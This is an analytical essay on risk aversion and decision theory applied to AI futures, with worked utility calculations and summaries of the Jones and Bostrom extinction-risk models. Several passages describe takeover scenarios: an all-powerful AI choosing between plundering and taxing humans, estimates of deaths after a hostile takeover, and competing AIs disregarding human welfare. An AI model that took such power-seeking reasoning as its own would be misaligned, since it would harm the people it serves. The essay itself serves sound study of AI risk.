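# Risk Aversion and Humanity's Gambles on AI Outcomes

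## The choice between a bleak but steady future and a volatile one

Risk aversion is a preference for a narrow spread of possible results over a wider spread with the same average. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, gives the example of a person who would rather have 50 units of some good for certain than an even chance of 25 or 75. Economists usually study risk aversion in decisions about money, but some philosophers now ask whether it should also guide decisions on behalf of humanity, where one possible result is extinction. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make the question practical, because a society may have to choose between a future that is poor but predictable and one that could turn out very well or very badly.

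### Two futures under advanced AI

In the bleak but steady future, a single AI system, or a bloc acting as one, holds all effective power. Humans survive, but they have little welfare and no say in how the world runs. In the volatile future, several AI systems of similar strength compete or fight. Humans might regain control of their affairs, but they might also die out or live on in conditions worse than death.

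It is not obvious why an AI system that cares nothing for humans would keep them alive. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives an economist's answer. Thompson imagines an AI far more capable than any human, which wants zinc that humans produce and which nobody can punish or escape. In each period it can take everything or levy a tax. Taking everything yields a large amount S at once, but people who have lost everything stop producing much, so the yield drops to a small amount s in every later period. A tax yields a middling amount T in every period. Let δ be the AI's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a gain in the next period counts relative to the same gain now. The tax then pays at least as well as plunder when

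δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With made-up yields of S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the condition holds for any δ of one half or more. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough, and calls the result a "rational autocrat". The weak point is the assumption that human labour stays worth taxing. Thompson defends it by comparative advantage, since the AI has better uses for its computing power than making zinc. But if the AI could get more from the land and energy that humans use than from the humans themselves, its patience would not protect them.

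*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives another reason humans might survive. Sparing them would probably take less than a billionth of an all-powerful AI's eventual resources, so even a weak preference for keeping them alive could be enough. The notes still put the chance of human extinction after a hostile AI takeover at around 25%, and the expected share of living people killed at around 50%. The notes present both figures as rough guesses, but they show that a steady, bleak order with guaranteed survival is an idealisation, since it leaves out the takeovers that go worse.

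*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay that contrasts one controlling AI with a population of rivals, gives two reasons for hope about the volatile world of many systems. People there can learn from the failures of the first systems and build better successors. One hostile system also need not decide the outcome, provided that defence is at least as easy as attack and enough of the other systems are friendly. The essay also gives the main reason for pessimism, which is that systems that spend resources on human welfare may lose ground to systems that spend nothing on it.

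War would increase that pressure. Redwood Research lists an industrial race among AI systems as one condition under which a faint concern for humans would no longer save them, because a competitor that paused to spare them could lose a substantial share of the gains. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that handing decisions to AI agents could make conflicts faster and larger, although such agents might also mediate disputes and monitor agreements.

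Thompson is more optimistic about rivalry. If humans can move their production from one AI's territory to another's, each AI has a reason to take less, and humans fare better than they would under a monopolist. But Thompson's bleakest scenario can also arise when there are many AI systems, each with such a weak claim on human output that none has a stake in its future. Whether rivalry helps or harms humans therefore depends on whether they can move elsewhere and whether their rulers expect to remain in power. These arguments, which are not based on observation, give good reason to expect a wide range of results from a volatile world but little basis for assigning any particular probability.

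The choice between a steady, bleak order and a volatile world assumes that the character of the single AI controlling the steady order is already known, or at least predictable, and that it is bleak. Without that knowledge, the single AI is volatile too. Much writing on AI calls this option the gamble. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, for example, treats the single AI as the all-or-nothing bet, because its builders get one attempt at giving it good aims and may fail.

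### Putting numbers on the choice

An outcome is one complete way things could turn out. Its probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is. There is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency, so the probabilities here have to express degrees of confidence. An outcome's value is how good it is, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a flourishing future is 100. All the figures in the following example are invented for illustration.

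| Option | Outcome | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady bleak order | Survival without power, little welfare | 10 | 100% |
| Volatile world | Human recovery and a flourishing future | 100 | 20% |
| Volatile world | Extinction | 0 | 75% |
| Volatile world | Lasting suffering | −100 | 5% |

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the steady bleak order it is simply 10. For the volatile world it is

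0.20 × 100 + 0.75 × 0 + 0.05 × (−100) = 20 − 5 = 15.

Someone who cares only about expected value therefore takes the gamble, but the margin is thin. If the chance of lasting suffering were 10% and the chance of extinction 70%, both worlds would be worth 10.

The best choice depends on how far apart the outcomes' values are, as well as on their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If carrying it is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10, then carrying the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it at home has an expected value of 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but carrying the umbrella now has an expected value of 4 and leaving it has 4.4,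 so the walker should leave it at home. In the AI example, a steady bleak order worth 16 would still rank between extinction and flourishing, but it would beat the gamble.

Setting extinction at 0 is a convenience, because adding the same amount to every value, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no recommendation. The scale also assumes that lasting suffering is as far below extinction as flourishing is above it. That assumption can affect the recommendations, so a reader who thinks the worst futures are far worse than that should expect different answers.

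### Why variance is a poor measure of danger

It is tempting to describe caution as a dislike of variance, the usual statistical measure of spread. Variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from the expected value, each weighted by its probability. The steady bleak order has a variance of 0. For the volatile world the distances from 15 are 85, 15 and 115, which gives

0.20 × 85² + 0.75 × 15² + 0.05 × 115² = 2,275.

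Of that total, 1,445 comes from the chance of recovery and about 661 from the chance of lasting suffering, so penalising variance in this case mostly means penalising the chance of recovery.

This can lead to absurd choices. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) considers an investor who scores each prospect by its expected payoff minus a multiple of its variance. One prospect pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chances. Another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5 in the same four circumstances, so it is never worse and sometimes better. With the multiple set at 1, the first scores 1.25 and the second 0.5625. The investor chooses the first because the extra unit in the second raises the variance by more than it raises the expected payoff.

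In the grimmer AI version, suppose the single AI would certainly impose lasting suffering, which has a value of −100 and no variance. The same scoring rule gives that future −100 and the volatile world 15 − 2,275 = −2,260. It therefore ranks certain suffering above a gamble in which suffering is the worst outcome and has a 5% chance.

No sensible theory of caution can favor a sure option that is no better than the worst outcome of a gamble. The gamble cannot turn out worse and may turn out better, so even someone who thinks only about the worst case has no reason to refuse it. The same is true in less extreme cases. If the volatile world could end only in recovery or extinction, and life under the steady order were worse than extinction, the most timid chooser should still prefer the volatile world. Steadiness has no value in itself, and its appeal depends on how the steady outcome compares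 with what might go wrong otherwise.

Variance also doesn't measure the direction of the spread. A prospect with a 90% chance of 20 and a 10% chance of −80 has the same expected value (10) and variance (900) as one with a 90% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of 100. Only the first carries a risk of something much worse than extinction.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proposed a better test, the mean-preserving spread, which moves some probability from the middle of a prospect towards both extremes while keeping the expected value the same. They proved that three descriptions of a riskier prospect are equivalent: it results from the safer one by a series of such spreads (or as the limit of such a series), it equals the safer one plus random noise that averages zero, and no chooser with a concave utility function prefers it to the safer one. (A utility function is concave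 when each further unit of the good adds less utility than the one before.) Higher variance does not guarantee any of the three. The test leaves many pairs unranked, including the two prospects with a variance of 900. A risk-averse chooser who gains nothing from value above 20 prefers the first, while one who gains nothing from value above 0 prefers the second.

To be risk-averse, whatever theory explains it, is to disprefer mean-preserving spreads. The volatile world is a mean-preserving spread of a sure 15, so every risk-averse chooser would rather have the sure 15. But the steady bleak order offers only 10, and the definition doesn't rank prospects with different expected values. The choice depends on the chooser's certainty equivalent, the sure outcome he or she considers exactly as good as the gamble, which varies with how risk-averse the chooser is and in what way. A mildly risk-averse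 person who considers the volatile world as good as a sure 12 still takes it over a sure 10, but someone who considers it only as good as a sure 3 does not.

### A gamble that humanity takes once

Most of what people know about handling risk comes from bets that they can repeat or share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of support for maximising expected utility (expected value calculated with utilities instead of values). One is that the policy tends to do well over many trials. If 10,000 separate civilisations each entered the volatile world, with independent results, their average would fall within one point of 15 more than nine times in ten. Humanity has a single draw, with a four in five chance of ending up with less than the steady 10, so it can't rely on the long-run average. This doesn't refute the calculation, because the other kind of support derives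 the rule from consistency requirements on preferences and doesn't depend on repetition.

People in the volatile world also cannot pool their risk, because they all win or lose together. A fire insurer survives because few of its houses burn in the same year. Buchak applies the same logic to charity. If two charities have equal chances of success, a donor who gives extra weight to bad results does better to split the money between them, unless they succeed and fail in exactly the same circumstances, in which case splitting has no benefit.

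Either choice may also have a permanent result. Extinction is permanent, which is a reason to prefer the steady option. But the steady, bleak order could be just as permanent, because nobody could remove an AI with no rivals, while some versions of the volatile world would leave room for later correction. The running example handles permanence crudely, by assigning each outcome a value for the whole future and ignoring the path that leads there.

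The choice also affects who will exist. Different events lead to different births, so after some generations the two futures would contain different people. A person born under the steady, bleak order could not complain of having missed a better life in the volatile world, because that person would never have existed there. Extinction would end present lives and prevent later ones, and philosophers disagree about whether the absence of good lives is a loss, and how large a loss. Of Redwood Research's two estimates, the 50% expected death rate concerns people now alive, while the 25% chance of extinction also concerns everyone who might come after them. Using a single scale of value means weighing the interests of both groups together, and scoring extinction as 0 assumes an answer to the disputed question of how to do that.

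Someone who accepts all the figures in the example may still refuse the gamble, for any of three reasons. They may value each further improvement in the future less than the one before, as in concave expected utility. They may give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, as in risk-weighted expected utility. Or, if they cannot tell whether the chance of recovery is 20% or 5%, they may lean towards the less favourable figure, as in ambiguity aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists both risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among the four major challenges to expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty.

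## Risk aversion as diminishing value: concave expected utility

Diminishing value is an old reason for refusing a favourable gamble. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of a 1738 paper, Bernoulli (1954) proposes replacing the accepted rule of averaging the possible gains with averaging their usefulness.

In the modern version, a utility function u gives each outcome x a number u(x), and the chooser ranks options by expected utility:

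EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. If the graph of u is a straight line, this ranks options exactly as expected value does. If u is concave, the graph flattens as x rises.

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of income, and the person must choose between a sure 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100. The gamble's outcomes have utilities of 0 and 10, which average 5. The sure 50 has a utility of about 7.1, so the person takes it. Rising from 50 to 100 would add only 2.9 to utility, while falling from 50 to 0 would subtract 7.1. The gamble's certainty equivalent is 25, because the square root of 25 is 5. Any concave function has a similar effect, since a step up from the average never adds more utility than an equal step down removes.

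Conversely, as Buchak points out, anyone who maximises expected utility and is risk-averse about some good must have a concave utility function for that good. Some common preferences, such as those in the economist Maurice Allais's examples, are inconsistent with maximising expected utility, whatever the shape of the utility function.

### Two standard utility functions

The exponential form is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax))/a,

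where e is about 2.718 and the positive number a sets the degree of caution. As a approaches 0, u(x) approaches x and the caution disappears. At a = 0.01, the steady bleak order has a utility of about 9.5. In the volatile world, flourishing has a utility of 63.2, extinction 0 and lasting suffering −171.8, so the expected utility is

0.20 × 63.2 + 0.75 × 0 + 0.05 × (−171.8) ≈ 4.1.

The chooser therefore takes the steady order. The following table repeats the calculation for other values of a.

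| a | Utility of the steady bleak order | Expected utility of the volatile world | Certainty equivalent of the volatile world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.002 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 0.0045 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.02 | 9.1 | −7.3 | −6.8 |

Each row uses a different utility function, so certainty equivalents can be compared across rows but utilities cannot. The preference switches near a = 0.0045. When a is above about 0.014, the chooser prefers certain extinction to the volatile world.

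Most of this caution comes from the 5% chance of lasting suffering, because the exponential curve gets steeper below zero. If that 5% were added to the chance of extinction instead, the chooser would accept the gamble until a reached about 0.018, four times the original switching point. Refusing the volatile world on these grounds therefore depends heavily on one small probability and on the value of −100 given to suffering.

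The other common form suits goods that cannot be negative, such as consumption c:

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

with the natural logarithm of c taking its place when γ = 1. Doubling consumption divides the worth of a further small unit by 2^γ, so at γ = 2 that unit is worth a quarter as much. Economists call γ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, because it fixes the attitude to proportional gambles. A person with γ = 1 is indifferent to an even chance of doubling or halving consumption, whether rich or poor, and a person with a higher γ refuses it. Aversion to gambles of a fixed size shrinks as consumption grows. Under the exponential form it stays the same at every level, and economists accordingly call a the coefficient of absolute risk aversion.

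The second form does not work directly on the running example. It is undefined for outcomes below zero, and when γ is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as c approaches zero. Using it for the future as a whole requires adding the outcomes to some positive starting amount, and the choice of that amount matters a great deal.

### Consumption, welfare and the value of the future

The case for concavity is strongest for one person's consumption. A thousand dollars matters more to someone struggling to pay rent than to a millionaire. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin (2000) attacks the wider use of this idea but accepts that it probably explains much of people's aversion to large financial risks. Economic models of AI, such as those by Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom, also apply concave functions to individuals' potential gains and losses.

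A concave function of a person's lifetime welfare represents the moral claim, held by prioritarians, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson 2022) sets out the standard formulation, in which the moral value of a distribution is the sum of a concave function of each person's welfare. Prioritarianism applies even when nobody faces any risk, because it concerns how to share benefits among people.

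Neither claim implies that the total value of the future has diminishing importance. If two futures contain the same kind of lives but one has ten times as many people, its total welfare is ten times as great, however sharply returns diminish within each life. A chooser should account for those diminishing returns when assigning values to outcomes. If flourishing is assigned a value of 100 rather than 1,000 because extra wealth does little for people who are already comfortable, then applying a concave function to the 100 for that same reason counts it twice.

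A concave function of total value therefore needs its own defence. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this attitude "pure" risk aversion, because it concerns value itself and not the money or lives that have value. It presupposes that outcomes have definite amounts of value before anyone considers gambles between them. The philosopher John Broome, whom they cite, thinks it is ambiguous at best how much better one outcome is than another. Buchak describes two ways of applying utility to morality. Either a moral chooser's utility function is an independently known measure of moral value, or moral value is whatever utility function represents a perfectly moral chooser's preferences. Utility and moral value are the same in both, so utility can't be a concave function of moral value. On either approach, an expected utility maximiser who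 accepts the example's values has to take the gamble. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which ties social choices to individuals' own expected utilities, gives another reason against applying a further concave function to the total.

The best argument for the curve comes from extreme gambles. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks attractive. But after 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and almost certainly dies that night. A mildly concave utility function doesn't prevent this. With square-root utility, each swap multiplies the utility of the prize by about 3.2 and its probability by 0.999,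 so the person accepts every swap. Within expected utility theory, only an upper limit on utility ensures that the person will eventually refuse, however fast the devil raises the prize.

An upper limit leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, which means that for some payoffs, no increase in size can make up for a slight fall in probability. Their example starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The prospect is then changed so that it saves ten times as many people in 99 out of 100 winning cases, and one person fewer in the remaining case. That seems a clear improvement. But making this change 1,000 times, with the same split of cases each time, produces a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and no chance of saving anyone otherwise. Someone who finds this final prospect no better than the original must therefore deny that at least one of the changes is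 an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity and its opposite, recklessness, implausible for many kinds of goods, so the devil's offers give no decisive reason to accept a limit on the value of the future.

### Value that the choice cannot affect

How close the world is to an upper limit depends on everything valuable in it, including things that no present choice can change. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could not become trivial just because wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies.

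The power form has a similar problem even without an upper limit. Suppose a chooser with γ = 1 applies it to the total value of history, past and future. If the past is worth 150 on the example's scale, the volatile world has a certainty equivalent of about 7.3, so the chooser takes the steady 10. If the past is worth 1,000, the certainty equivalent rises to about 13.9, and the chooser gambles. Learning that earlier civilisations were much happier than historians thought would therefore give this chooser a reason to risk extinction.

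Philosophers have used this kind of objection against averageism, the view that an outcome is as good as the average life in it, as Wilkinson notes in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. For an averageist, whether creating new people makes the world better depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* generalizes the problem to theories that don't simply add up separate contributions to value. Under these theories, which of two outcomes is better can depend on people the choice does not affect. A concave function of total value has this problem only when there is risk, because it always ranks a larger certain total above a smaller one.

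A defender could reply that a rich person reasonably accepts bets that a poor person declines, and that a rich past might have the same effect. But savings reduce the harm of a lost bet, while good lives in ancient Egypt would do nothing for people suffering in a war between AI systems.

The exponential form avoids the problem when the unaffected value is a known amount B. Adding B to every outcome gives

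u(B + x) = (1 − e^(−aB) × e^(−ax))/a.

The factor e^(−aB) is the same for every option, so it does not change their ranking. Similarly, Cox and Sadiraj (2001) note in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* that initial wealth does not affect attitudes to monetary gambles if absolute risk aversion is constant or the chooser is indifferent to risk.

The escape is incomplete if the distant value is uncertain and depends on the same events as the choice. In a case adapted from Beckstead and Thomas, a distant galaxy will contain a value of 1,000 if a fair coin lands heads, whatever anyone on Earth does. One policy on Earth adds a vast amount of value if the coin lands heads. Another adds 1,000 with a total probability of one in 10,000, and only if the coin lands tails. At a = 0.01, the chooser prefers the second policy, however much the first would add, because if the coin lands heads, the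 galaxy's value already brings utility so close to its upper limit that adding more value barely raises it.

That limit causes problems even when nothing distant is at stake. Collins observes in *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet* that exponential utility levels off at a maximum for anyone who is risk-averse, so some losses outweigh any possible gain. The maximum is 1/a, or 100 when a = 0.01. A loss of 70 from a starting point of 0 lowers utility by slightly more than 100, so the chooser refuses an even gamble between losing 70 and gaining any amount. Offered the steady order's sure 10, the same chooser would refuse an even chance between −60 and the best possible future. If the alternative to a good future were extinction, no improvement in the good future could justify the gamble unless its probability exceeded 9.5%.

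Less cautious choosers face the same problem with larger losses. At even odds, no gain can offset a loss of ln(2)/a, which is about 154 at a = 0.0045, where the chooser starts to refuse the volatile world. A loss that large would make a flourishing world far worse than extinction. Refusing to risk it at even odds is reasonable if 100 is about as good as the future can get, but much harder to defend if the best futures could be thousands of times better.

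### Rabin's argument from small bets

Rabin shows that concave utility for money has an even more general problem. The argument assumes only that the utility function is increasing and concave, and that at every level of wealth the person would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, which sounds like ordinary caution.

Let W be the person's wealth. Refusing the bet means that the 11 dollars above W are worth no more in total than the 10 dollars below it, so on average each is worth at most 10/11 as much. Because the function is concave, the dollar at W + 11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at W − 10. The person would also refuse the bet with $21 more, so the dollar at W + 32 is worth at most 10/11 of 10/11, or about five sixths, of the dollar at W − 10. If the person keeps refusing the bet at each further $21 step, a dollar is worth less than a fiftieth as much once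 wealth has risen by $900. The value of further gains shrinks so quickly that even unlimited gains add only a limited amount of value. This person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any sum, however large.

Larger bets give equally strange results. Someone who always refuses to risk losing $1,000 for an equal chance of gaining $1,050 must also refuse to risk losing $20,000 for an equal chance of any gain, however large. Similar results hold even if the person refuses the smaller bet only below a certain level of wealth. Someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000 must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670 when their wealth is $340,000.

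Rabin also revisits a case from the economist Paul Samuelson, whose colleague refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200 but would have accepted 100 such bets together. If the colleague would refuse the single bet at every wealth level in a wide enough range, expected utility theory requires refusing the 100 bets as well. Yet together the 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and a one in 2,300 chance of losing any money.

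Nebel and Stefánsson use the argument against prioritarianism. Suppose that, at every level of welfare, someone would rather have two people equally well off than have one 0.9 units lower and the other 1 unit higher. If a unit is a year of very happy life, this seems a modest concern for equality. But for a prioritarian it implies that, when one person is 8 units worse off than another, raising the worse-off person to the other's level is better than giving the better-off person any benefit, however large. A prioritarian can either give up the concern about small inequalities or accept the extreme conclusion about large ones.

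One reply to Rabin is to question the assumption that people would refuse the small bet across a wide range of wealth. Gelman (2005) calls this the key premise, and a strong one. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, doubts that it holds for an individual's preferences at a single time. Armendt might refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 now, but would accept it with $100,000 more in the bank. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, calculate how risk-averse a person must be to refuse a small bet over a given range of wealth. They find that the paradoxical results require levels of risk aversion outside the range that empirical studies support.

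Cox and Sadiraj offer a different defence, pointing out that Rabin's result applies to the utility of final wealth but not to the utility of income, which is defined over gains and losses from a fixed starting point of zero. They construct a concave function of income, and someone with this function would refuse the $100 and $110 bet but accept sensible large ones. However, someone who cared only about income would invest the same amount in risky assets whether rich or poor. Cox and Sadiraj consider this implausible, so they also propose a function that treats income and initial wealth as separate inputs.

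Experiments support the idea that the starting point matters. In *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017) distinguish two changes that lead to the same final wealth. In one, a person becomes richer and then faces the original gains and losses. In the other, the extra money is included in each prize. They conclude from their experiments that people refuse the small bet because they judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and that the curvature of utility plays no empirical role. They credit Cox and colleagues with the first experimental evidence that people refuse small bets in the way Rabin assumed, which weakens the objection that his premise is false.

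If Bleichrodt and colleagues are right, we can't infer the right value of a from people's everyday caution with small sums. Someone who rejects the volatile world because of diminishing value has to defend their choice of a directly, as a judgement about how much it matters that a future is better.

The replies that help with money also work less well for the value of the future. A chooser with a = 0.01 refuses an even chance of losing 10 or gaining 11 units of value at every level, as Rabin's premise requires. On Armendt's reply, the chooser would refuse that gamble at some levels and accept it at others, but then the choice again depends on how much value exists in the past or far away. Cox and Sadiraj's reply would measure value as a gain or loss from a starting point. For money, the starting point is usually what a person already has. In the choice between the two AI futures, it could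 be the world before the AI systems took over, the steady bleak order, or extinction. Survival without power is a loss from the first of these and a gain from the last.

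## Economic models of how much extinction risk to accept for advanced AI

Economists who model the AI gamble set the utility of death at 0 and apply a concave function to each person's consumption. They estimate the utility of an ordinary year of life from what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. They value the future as the sum of these utilities over people and years. Because they don't apply another concave function to the total, the models contain no pure risk aversion. Any caution in their results comes from the diminishing value of extra consumption, or of extra years of life, to the people who receive it.

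### Faster growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became the journal article *The AI Dilemma* (2024), imagines a planner who wants the greatest expected welfare for everyone. The planner can run a powerful AI for any number of years, T. Each year raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. (In Thompson's model δ was a discount factor, but here it is a risk.) If consumption starts at c₀, survivors end up with c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume c for ever. Population size and the discount rate scale every option equally, so the planner only has to maximise

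e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of use costs δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times what extinction would destroy. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of a small extra unit of consumption. The planner stops when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left-hand side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates its current size from what Americans pay for safety, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. When γ is at least 1, v rises as people get richer, because further consumption adds less and less utility while death still removes all of it.

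The power utility function from the previous section needs an added constant. Without it, every living person's utility is negative when γ is above 1, which would make death, at 0, look preferable. With today's consumption set at 1 and v at 6, the function becomes u = 6 + ln c for γ = 1 (log utility) and u = 7 − 1/c for γ = 2. Utility has no upper limit in the first case but can never exceed 7 in the second.

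The following table gives the planner's best choice when g is 10% and δ is 1% a year.

| γ | Consumption afterwards | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

Here g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. With log utility, v equals 6 + ln c, so ln c must reach 4, a 55-fold rise in consumption. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, so consumption needs to rise by only 57%. The same evidence about the value of life can therefore justify a one-in-three chance of extinction or a 4% chance, depending on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines.

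If δ is 2%, the ratio g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Curvature affects when the planner stops but not whether the planner starts, because Jones fits every version of the function to the same value of life today. At 10% growth, the dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Both values of δ are invented for illustration, and nobody can measure the real one precisely enough to say which side of the line it falls on. An undetectable difference in δ could therefore move a planner with log utility from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

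Under this rule, the acceptable risk also differs between rich and poor people. At γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for the same growth. With log utility, which is less sharply curved, that person's limit is 1.9%.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In a second version of the model, the planner decides once whether to adopt the AI, and all the extinction risk falls at that moment. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, an extreme form of what economists call a singularity. The AI may also halve the death rate. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that the planner accepts in each case.

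| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, the planner would accept at most a 7.1% chance of extinction, even for infinite consumption. Utility is 6 today and can't exceed 7, so if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, infinite consumption would justify a one-in-seven risk. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer higher values of γ.

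Longer lives reverse the planner's caution because they add years, and utility is limited only within each year. In this model, the value of the future is roughly the utility of a year divided by an effective discount rate that includes the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the effective rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A planner would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction for this gain even if nobody's consumption improved. This effect accounts for most of the jump in the last two columns.

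Giving more weight to later generations can then either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If the AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, since more is at stake. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure depends on a discount rate close to zero, 0.05% with the AI compared with 0.55% without it, which makes the future with the AI worth about eleven times as much. It also assumes an unchanged birth rate, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. Jones checks the result with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner still accepts a risk of up to 50%, but only if the planner thinks that twice as many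 years of life are twice as good.

### Counting the years of people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, begins with length of life and leaves consumption aside. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that served human interests might cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

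(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. Most of that tolerance comes from the assumption about medicine. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The planner may also be able to wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r, while people go on dying at a yearly rate m₀ (1/40), which a successful launch would cut to m₁ (1/1,400). Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the danger of the launch by more than it costs in ordinary deaths. The best delay is

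t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk is 50% at first and falls by a tenth each year, the planner waits 9.4 years and launches at a risk of about 19%. If it is 20% at first, the planner waits only eight months. Long delays pay only when the risk is high and safety work proceeds at a middling pace. Rapid progress soon finishes the job, and with very slow progress people die waiting for little improvement. The plan is also consistent over time, since a planner who repeats the calculation a year later finds that the remaining wait is a year shorter.

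Bostrom then adds a discount rate, a better quality of life and diminishing returns to years lived. The paper's formulas imply the following thresholds for choosing between launching now and never launching, though the paper states only the first. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| People discount later years by 3% a year | 44% |
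| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 72% |
| Utility of discounted years is concave, with γ = 0.26 | 61% |

Curvature makes less difference here than either of the other assumptions, and its effect on timing is similarly modest. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include a case where the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The planner launches at once without curvature, but with it waits 1.1 years and launches at a risk of 17.9%. If the starting risk is 50%, curvature lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, by which time the risk is 20.6%.

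The effect is small because the utility function curves only slightly. Health economists have estimated that the utility of a lifespan rises with its length to a power of between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom therefore uses values of γ from 0.15 to 0.35, far below the values of 2 and 3 that produce caution about consumption. At all of these lower values, utility has no upper limit. An exponential function fitted to the same evidence gives broadly similar delays, although it can imply much more caution when the potential gain is very large.

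Such a gentle curve may not describe people's attitudes to staking their lives. As Bostrom observes, few people would accept a coin flip between immediate death and twice their remaining years. Someone with γ = 0.26 would also refuse it, but would accept if winning meant about 2.6 times their remaining years, or 102 more years for someone with 40 left. Many people would presumably refuse that too, in which case evidence about ordinary health choices understates their caution.

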